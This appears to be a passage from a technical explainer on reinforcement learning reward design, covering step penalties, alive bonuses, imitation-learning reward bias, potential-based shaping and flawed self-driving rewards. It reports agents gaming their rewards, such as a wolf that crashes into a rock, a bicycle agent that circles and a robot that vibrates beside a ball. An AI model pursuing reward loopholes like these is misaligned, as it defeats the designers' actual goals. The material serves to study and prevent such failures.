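An action that is certain to kill the agent at once has an expected return of zero. If no reward is negative, no action has a negative expected return and at least one has a positive one, so the agent never takes a certainly fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has an expected return below zero, so the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

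Death is worth zero reward, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but shifting them does. Death is the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use rewards in the negative range as a safety measure, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

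Theorem 7 covers only immediate and certain death, so it gives less protection than it may seem to. Although the reckless agent's rewards were all positive, its best policy halved its expected lifetime.

The assumption that the agent knows its world also matters. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its world during a single life, becomes increasingly confident that the world is safe, because every step it survives counts as evidence and it can never learn from its own death. Agents like those in Eden can learn from their deaths, because their training covers many episodes and includes the deaths.

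Theorem 8 requires every reward to be negative, but most tasks with a step penalty also offer a positive reward for success. In those tasks, whether early death is the best choice depends on how likely the agent is to succeed and how long success would take.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

A simple game that spread widely on the Chinese internet in 2021 had this mixture of rewards. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, describes how researchers trained an AI wolf to catch sheep. The wolf received 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock, and −0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock, which ended its life.

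Suppose a chase lasts T seconds, succeeds with probability q, and ends the game whether or not it succeeds. Its expected return is 10q − 0.1T, while an instant crash scores −1. Crashing is therefore better than a 20-second chase if q is below 0.1, and better than a 60-second chase if q is below 0.5. If the chase takes more than 110 seconds, crashing is better even if the wolf is certain to succeed. If a wolf that fails still has to hit the rock to stop the penalties, q must be higher to justify a chase of 20 seconds, at about 0.18 or more.

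A wolf that chases for 20 seconds without catching anything scores −2. If it learns to crash at once, its return rises to −1 while its life shrinks to almost nothing. The effect is stronger than in Eden, where total reward fell slightly as lifetimes dropped. The wolf's figures follow from the rules of the game, and ChinAI doesn't report its actual scores.

Crashing was probably a local optimum. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. A wolf that can catch a sheep in 20 seconds scores 8, far more than it gets by crashing into the rock. But a poor hunter has no immediate reason to keep trying, and a wolf that always crashes gets no practice at hunting.

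### When the best policy is to take the bad exit

More training won't help if early death is the best policy. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives an example of this that is small enough to solve exactly.

The world is a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one of the inner squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth 1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Every square other than the exits gives the same reward, and the chapter shows how the best policy changes as that reward varies. There is no discounting.

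| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about −1.6 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.43 to −0.09 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk falling into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take a longer, safer route to the good exit |
| −0.02 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

The values left out of the table have other best policies. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lists the best move for each square in a flipped version of the same grid. With a penalty above about 1.6, an agent in the starting square heads towards the bad exit.

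A rough calculation explains the figure of 1.6. The good exit is five moves from the start and the bad one is four. A move succeeds four times in five, so it takes about 1.25 steps on average. The extra move is worth making only if its expected total penalty is less than 2, the difference between the two exits' rewards. The break-even penalty is therefore 2/1.25 = 1.6 per step. This calculation ignores where sideways slips take the agent.

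Unlike the wolf, this agent knows its world perfectly and has made no mistake. The fault lies entirely in the size of the penalty.

Smaller penalties do harm too. At −0.04, the best policy avoids a shortcut that passes the bad exit. At −0.1, it takes the shortcut, even though the exit rewards haven't changed. A designer who raised the penalty a little to save time would get an agent that reaches the bad exit more often. Its average episode might well be shorter, which could look like an improvement.

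### When the agent learns from an expert

A step penalty can also appear without anyone choosing it. In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a designer-written reward. A popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and gives the agent a higher reward for actions with a higher D.

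Programmers commonly use one of two formulas to turn D into a reward. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the second, log D, is never positive. If the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert, so that D is 0.5, the first gives 0.69 and the second gives −0.69. Both encourage imitation, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that these methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. The first formula therefore acts as a bonus for continuing the episode, and the second as a penalty.

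In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Termination bias can help when finishing the task is the only way to end an episode, but it does harm when the agent can end the episode sooner by failing.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a world of two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained classifier gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the second, so the expert's route scores about 0.77 with a discount factor of 0.99. An imitating agent can score higher by delaying the end. If it goes back to the first state once before finishing, it earns almost nothing for the backward move but collects the 0.30 twice, for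 a score of about 1.06.

Allowing rewards of either sign doesn't necessarily fix this. Kostrikov and colleagues discuss the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the agent's actions look like the expert's and negative when they don't. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert.

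*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that isolate the problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep moving in the first test and end the episode in the second.

Two of three GAIL implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one of them on a task that suited its bias could easily mistake the bias for skill at imitation.

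Another program learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded segments. The segments were of equal length, and the program ignored whether an episode had ended early. Since every step in these tests has the same reward, all the segments had the same total reward, and the program learned nothing from comparing them. It kept the random reward it started with, so some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

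Larger tasks show a similar pattern. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. On three walking and hopping tasks, agents with log D scored close to zero, while agents with −log(1 − D) scored 1 or more, roughly the expert's level. Both formulas worked well on two other tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes always run to a fixed time limit, so the agent can't escape a penalty by falling over. The two formulas differ by more than a constant, but these results are still what we would expect from the argument about adding a constant.

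### A reward for the state after death

Kostrikov and colleagues propose replacing the fixed reward of zero after death with a learned one. They add a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and the classifier learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. Entering this state should earn the agent little if the expert's recordings rarely end there, and more if they always do.

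If the agent receives a reward of d per step in this state, its return from the moment it enters is d/(1 − γ), or 100d with γ = 0.99. Adding a constant c to every reward, including d, then adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, however long the agent lives, so it can't change the ranking of policies.

The change made a large difference in two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With the positive formula and the usual reward of zero for the state after the end, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. When the reward for that state was learned instead, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

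Jena and colleagues object that a single state after death doesn't show how the episode ended. In one of their tasks, the agent faces four doors of different colours and should open the red one, but opening any door ends the episode. If much of the return comes after the episode ends, an agent may gain nearly as much by opening a wrong door. They compared the method with GAIL under log D and under the formula that allows rewards of either sign. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent completed the task.

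| Task | Always-negative reward | Learned reward after the end | Reward of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door out of four | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Cross a room without touching lava | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The four-door result is about what an agent would get by choosing a door at random. However, each figure comes from only 60 trials (20 for each of three training runs), and Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

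Their preferred formula is the one that Kostrikov and colleagues found could lead agents to stop early, and in Wang's comparison it scored close to zero on the same three tasks as log D. It may work better in the door and lava tasks because an episode there lasts only about ten steps when the agent behaves like the expert, and an untrained agent can't end an episode just by falling over.

Given this objection, a simple extension is to use a separate state for each kind of ending. A classifier that saw experts reach the goal but never the lava could then give the two endings different rewards. This would work only if the environment reported how each episode ended. Jena and colleagues note that adding even a single state may be impossible when a researcher can't modify the environment.

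### The alive bonus and its opposite fault

A designer who writes the reward by hand has a simpler option, an alive bonus, which is the opposite of a step penalty because it adds a fixed positive reward for each step survived. A bonus of 0.6 raises the return of the creature that lives for 16 steps above that of the one that drinks until it starves.

The bonus also works where a penalty for dying failed. Without discounting, the careful agent receives it for 100 steps on average and the reckless agent for only 50, so any bonus above 1 per step makes the careful policy better. With γ = 0.99, the bonus has to be about 3 per step, compared with about 300 for the penalty for dying.

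A reward for surviving can cause the opposite fault, where the agent stays alive without doing anything useful. In the grid world, any positive reward per step makes the agent avoid the good exit as well as the bad one. With a discount factor of γ, collecting a bonus of b per step forever is worth b/(1 − γ), so finishing a task immediately is worthwhile only if the reward for it is larger than that. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1, the reward has to be more than 10.

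Jena and colleagues saw this happen in imitation learning. With the always-positive formula, agents completed the task in at most 3% of trials in each of five tasks, and their episodes ran to the time limit. The researchers also analyzed a simplified case where the agent earns a fixed reward for each action the expert would take and nothing for any other. An agent can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions without ever finishing. Stalling this way earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and most designers use a much higher one.

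An agent can score high despite the fault if the score includes an alive bonus. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. Their classifier had learned nothing and always gave D = 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. The agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score. Hopper's own reward includes 1 for each step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would score about the same.

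In a survival game like Eden, the designer wants the agent to live long, so an alive bonus is a more natural choice there than in a task the agent should finish. But a bonus can be too large even when survival is useful. One of Wang's formulas gave every action a reward between 1 and about 2.7, however little the action resembled the expert's. Agents trained on it failed at one of the walking tasks and did poorly at three others, including Hopper. Wang suggests that the guaranteed reward interfered with learning early in training, when the agent received it for actions that looked nothing like the expert's.

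## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Step penalties and alive bonuses can change the best policy because their total depends on how long the agent lives. A shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if its total over an episode is the same whatever the agent does. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of shaping rewards achieves this, and that no other kind leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. Applying their result takes extra care when episodes can end in more than one way, as when an agent can either die or finish the task.

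### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

In the best-known failure of an ordinary bonus, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 theorem, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading back, so it could keep earning reward without ever arriving.

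Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a reward for keeping the bicycle balanced, which could also produce this circling. The reward is a kind of alive bonus, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be never to turn towards it.

A bonus for touching the ball, like the one in Murphy's football example, caused a similar problem in a soccer robot. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate rapidly.

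Klassen illustrates the fault with a row of four squares leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, any other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that steps forward and back gains 1 each time, and if it never stops, it will eventually collect more reward than it could by going straight to the goal.

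### Paying for changes in potential

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent undoes its progress. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in states that seem more promising. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent is trained with. In Klassen's example, the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward now earns a bonus of 3 and a step back costs an extra 3, so going back and forth gains nothing from the shaping. The soccer robot could have a potential of 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, it would gain 1 on making contact and lose 1 on breaking it, and vibrating would be pointless.

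To see why this works for a whole episode, suppose the agent starts in state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T after T steps. The table shows what each step's shaping reward contributes to the return.

| Step | Shaping reward | Contribution after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
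| … | … | … |
| T | γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁) | γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) |

In the last column, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term for a state in the middle of the episode. When we add up the column, they all cancel:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the other term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

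The same argument works from any later state. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action available there by the same potential, so the best action is still the best. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of online notes, points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, falling short of the best policy by exactly the same margin as before. The notes credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975, long before the theorem became standard in reinforcement learning.

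Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary: for any other shaping reward, there is some task with the same states and actions in which adding it changes the best policy. A designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards or how actions lead from one state to another can therefore safely use only potential-based shaping. In a particular task, another bonus may be harmless, as an alive bonus is when all episodes have the same length. Later work relaxed the assumption that the necessity proof makes about which transitions between states are possible.

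Researchers have since extended the guarantee, and Forbes and colleagues review this work. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time, or if the agent sees only part of its world and the potential depends on its beliefs. With several agents, potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that one extension, a 2015 method for converting any bonus into potential-based form, was wrong because its guarantee covers only the first action of an episode. They proposed fading the shaping reward to zero during training instead.

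### When episodes can end in different states

When the agent can die, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) matters again, because the agent's actions help determine where and when the episode ends. The 1999 theorem covered tasks that never end and tasks with a single final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the guarantee can fail when a task has several final states with different potentials.

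Suppose a path leads past a safe exit to a pit, and the designer wants the agent to leave by the exit. The task reward is 5 for leaving by the exit and 0 for falling into the pit. The potential measures progress along the path, so it is 0 at the start, 2 at the exit and 9 at the pit. Rewards are not discounted.

| Ending | Task reward | Final potential | Shaped return | Shaped return if both final potentials are 0 |
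|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Safe exit | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

With the original potentials, the agent's return is 9 for the pit and 7 for the exit, although every shaping reward has the form the theorem requires. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which restores the original returns of 0 for the pit and 5 for the exit. If the pit's edge has a potential of 9, the agent still gains 9 on its way there but loses all 9 when it falls.

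Giving no shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ earlier proposed, doesn't solve the problem. The sum then stops at the potential of the state before the ending. If the pit's edge has a potential of 9 and the exit's threshold has a potential of 2, the pit still scores higher, by 9 to 7.

With discounting, a positive potential at death also rewards the agent for dying sooner. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 9 adds about 8.1 to the return of an agent that dies at step 10, but only 3.3 if it dies at step 100. Without discounting, giving every ending the same potential would not change how behaviours rank. With discounting, it would favour shorter episodes if the potential is positive and longer ones if it is negative.

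The incentive to die early that the step penalty creates is a special case of this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.4 per step corresponds to a potential of 40 in every state, including death.

Grześ also sets the potential to zero at time limits, since a limit can stop different runs in different states. This is correct if the agent counts no reward after the cutoff. However, learners that estimate the reward they would have earned after the cutoff, as Gymnasium's documentation recommends, should keep the potential there. Their estimate comes from shaped rewards, so it is already lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the potential kept at the cutoff.

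### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, even if the designer wants a different ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the creature on the line of squares got a higher return by drinking until it starved than by shuttling between food and water. Any potential that is zero at death changes both returns by the same amount, so drinking until it starved would still have the higher return.

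Shaping also cannot supply a missing incentive to reach the goal, which has to come from the original reward, as Müller and Kudenko note in their paper on improving the effectiveness of shaping. It is unknown whether the altered reward in Eden had the potential-based form.

### What an agent learns in limited time

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines how shaping affects learning in Q-learning, a common method in which an agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for each state s. Given the same experiences, both agents change their Q-values by the same amounts, and under the usual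 rules for choosing actions, they choose their next action with the same probabilities.

The potential therefore works like a first guess at each state's value, and a bad guess can slow learning. In a world without randomness, the number of steps an agent needs to find a goal can grow only polynomially with the size of the world if its initial estimates are too high, but can grow exponentially if they are too low.

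Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small step towards the goal. With γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 50 to one of 50.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

They mainly propose adding the same offset to the potential of every state except terminal states, whose potential stays at zero. This shifts the reward for each ordinary step by a constant and compensates on the last step, so the best policy doesn't change. They tested different offsets in a grid world where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the offset matched their initial Q-values.

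When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, even with the best offset, some agents in the five runs learned the route very quickly and others never learned it. The offset had created a large positive reward for any ending, including a time limit, and some agents kept returning to the square where the time limit had once stopped them.

A test on Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, comes closer to the problem of shortened lives. The agent earned 1 for every step until the pole fell or the cart left its track. Offsets that added a positive amount to each step left performance close to zero, while agents with zero or negative offsets learned faster than those without shaping.

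The agents probably learned to end the episode for the immediate reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the offset adds 1 to each ordinary step. Every ordinary state then has a potential of about −100, and the rise to zero at the end adds 100 to the last step's reward. Ignoring the time limit, an agent that fails immediately gets a discounted return of 101, and one that balances the pole forever gets 200. Balancing is better by 99, the same margin as without shaping. But to an agent whose value estimates start near zero, failing initially looks better, because it gives a reward of 101 and any other step gives 2.

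In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, an offset of the same sign was useful. The reward was −1 per step, and the episode ended at the top of the hill or after 200 steps. Agents solved the task reliably only with an offset that added 0 or 1 per step, and those with 1 did best. The extra reward for ending an episode usually encouraged the right behaviour, because the car could end an episode itself only by reaching the top.

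Forbes and colleagues studied exploration bonuses, another kind of shaping. These bonuses may depend on everything an agent has done so far, so a potential that depends only on the current state can't represent them. Their method gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, adjusted for discounting. They also tried subtracting each bonus ten steps after giving it, or at the end of the episode if that came sooner.

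They tested these methods with PPO in a small maze where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In one setting, with a discount factor of 0.995, the average episode lengths at the end of training were:

| Exploration bonus | Steps per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 61 |
| Taken back on the last step | 636 |
| Taken back on the last step, after subtracting the average bonus | 52 |
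| Taken back ten steps later | 38 |

Agents with no bonus almost never reached the goal. With the ordinary bonus they reached it but took longer than necessary, because visiting any square added a little reward. Taking the bonus back on the last step preserved the best policy in theory, but agents trained this way did no better than those with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a large deduction at the end can teach an agent to treat the final part of an episode as bad. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus made the deduction much smaller.

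The deduction caused worse trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. To cancel an early bonus exactly, the method has to divide it by the discount factor once for every step that has passed since. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that agents trained this way never scored a point, although each version was run only once. None of the earlier methods that preserve the best policy outperformed an ordinary exploration bonus.

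Their method estimates each action's value for the task separately from its value for exploration. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look better than a good one. Because the method uses information about the task's rewards, it can allow bonuses whose total depends on what the agent does. All three versions scored higher on average than the ordinary bonus, but the researchers report a statistically significant advantage for only one.

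Another approach is to learn the potential from recorded data. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) did this in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* for simulated robots with missing sensors, using recordings of robots that had all their sensors. A recorded robot may have succeeded by reacting to something the new agent can't see. To allow for this, their method estimates an upper limit on the return available from each state and uses that limit as the state's potential.

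They chose an algorithm other than PPO because PPO often learns from rewards summed over many steps, and most of the shaping terms cancel in that sum before they can guide the agent. The cancellation evidently isn't always complete, since Forbes and colleagues used PPO in the maze and saw large differences.

Across 18 combinations of task and missing sensors, the learned potentials raised the best return by 29% on average compared with no shaping, but the median gain was only 9%. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they raised the average best return from 1,450 to 2,762 when the angle of the thigh joint was hidden, though scores varied widely between the five runs. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they lowered the return from 3,750 to 2,963 when one of its rotation speeds was hidden.

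Potentials from a standard method that ignores the missing sensors did worse, lowering the average return by 15%. When Hopper's forward speed was hidden, these potentials cut the robot's best return from 3,321 to 1,038, about what it would earn by standing still.

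## Where have designers or attackers produced rewards that favour early failure?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) calculated the return that nine published rewards for self-driving cars would give to a few simple trips. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays safely parked.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and loses 1. Its return is 3, while a parked car's is 0, because the designer's crash penalty is too small to cancel the reward for the driving before it.

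### Scoring a crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and added some from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details.

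They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, one in which it never moves, and one in which it arrives safely. They left out discounting and assumed that the car drives almost optimally under the reward until any crash. This assumption raises the crash trip's return, but most of the gaps they found are too wide for it to matter. They couldn't score one of the ten rewards because collisions seem to be impossible in its task.

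Knox and colleagues analysed the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They assumed a trip of 1 km, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that causes total damage and pushes the car fully out of its lane.

| Part of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each metre of progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
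| −0.00002 for total collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 for being fully in the other lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for a parked car to get a higher return than one that drives and gets wrecked.

Return can also rise under this reward while episodes get shorter. The time limit for a 1 km trip is six minutes, so a parked car's episode lasts at least that long. If a car drives at 60 km/h and crashes halfway, the episode lasts about 30 seconds. If an agent first stood still and then learned to drive this badly, its return would rise from 0 to 501 while its episodes became twelve times shorter. The reward would encourage this change, though no one reported seeing it in training.

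The same comparison for five of the other rewards gives these returns:

| Task and main source of reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City streets, matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City streets, matching a target speed and keeping clear of other cars | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout, speed | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
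| Intersection, getting across | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the intersection reward ranks the trips correctly. In the first row, the car earns 18,000 for its speed before it crashes, far more than the penalties of 100 for hitting a vehicle and 1,000 for one second in the oncoming lane.

Arriving safely has the highest return under all nine rewards, so none of them makes a crash the best outcome for a car that can drive well. The danger is for a car that can't drive well, because most of these rewards give it a higher return for driving badly than for not driving at all.

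Two of the rewards make even an immediate crash better than staying parked, the same incentive as for the wolf that ran into a rock. In the third row, a parked car loses about 10 a second, mostly for not moving at the target speed. The penalty for a collision is 50, so after about five seconds the car would have done better to crash at the start. The penalty for running out of time is also 50, so waiting doesn't avoid it. At the roundabout, a parked car loses 50 before time runs out, while a car that crashes at once and leaves its lane loses about 11.

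One of the seven rewards that failed the test was for a racing video game and had no separate penalty for crashing. Knox and colleagues say that this reward shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards.

### How many crashes would the rewards accept?

A reward can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still favour dangerous driving. Knox's slides give the example of a reward worth 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the 0 for staying parked, so an agent trained on this reward should drive, although few people would accept that risk of a crash.

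Knox and colleagues applied this idea to the two rewards that had passed the first test. For each reward, they looked for the indifference point, which is the probability of arriving safely that makes the expected return from driving equal to that from staying parked.

The intersection reward gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. The researchers assumed that crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres. A safe crossing therefore takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway, after ten steps, scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits for the full 20 seconds allowed scores 100 × −0.01 = −1.

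If p is the chance of a safe crossing, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is about five safe crossings for every crash. Counting half a crossing for the trip that ends in a crash, the car covers about 5.6 crossings per collision, or 0.11 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 110 metres is as good as one that never sets off.

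Much of this tolerance for crashes comes from the step penalty. Without it, waiting would score 0, crossing 1 and crashing −10, so the car would need ten safe crossings per crash instead of five. A penalty of only 0.01 per step nearly doubles the acceptable crash rate because it lowers the score for waiting.

The other reward was for driving through a crowd, and its indifference point was 1.02 km per collision. This was the strictest of the nine, yet under it a car could still be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States. For the intersection reward to require even that driver's level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

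The comparison is somewhat biased against the rewards because the simulated trips are short and take place where crashes are likely, while the human figures cover all kinds of roads and count only collisions reported to the police. But even if places like these made up a fiftieth of the distance people drive, and every human crash happened there, the crash rate allowed by the crowd-driving reward would still be about 40 times the drunk teenager's.

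Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. An agent crashes constantly early in training, so a large penalty can teach it to stay still instead of learning to drive. However, a penalty that suits an agent at that stage is too small once its driving has improved. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning, but argue that designers should help it in other ways, such as starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well.

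Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, for example to keep the car in the centre of its lane or to encourage overtaking. One reward penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, as potential-based shaping does.

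Only three of the eight reported the agents' return. The other five used different measures, so a reader who sees frequent crashes can't easily tell whether the agent learned badly or the reward encouraged collisions.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again until they were satisfied. The practice is common outside driving too. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

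In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty to study how reward design can go wrong. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. At each step the agent has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

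The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when fed and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly. Every episode lasts 200 steps and the agent can't starve, so the rewards in this study can encourage the wrong behaviour but can't shorten the agent's life.

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a good reward stays good when the learning method changes. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, using several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards under each setting by how much time the agents spent fed during training. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since they averaged only ten runs for each reward and setting.

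They then repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times to rule out chance. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over all of training, agents averaged about 47 fed steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. The researchers compared 107 rewards across four algorithms, and for most pairs of algorithms the rankings were again almost unrelated. The rankings from PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, agreed the most, with a correlation of 0.25. In ten runs, one reward led to about 46 fed steps per episode with a deep Q-network and almost none with A2C. The gap was still large in 30 further runs, at about 28 steps against 3. Some narrowing was to be expected, because this reward had been picked out for its extreme result.

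A reward is overfitted to a learning method if it works well with that method and poorly with others. If a designer tunes a reward until one algorithm behaves well, the reward may fail when someone else uses it or when the designer changes a setting.

#### What experts did with an hour and four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants from four American research universities to see how people design rewards in practice. All had experience of reinforcement learning. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

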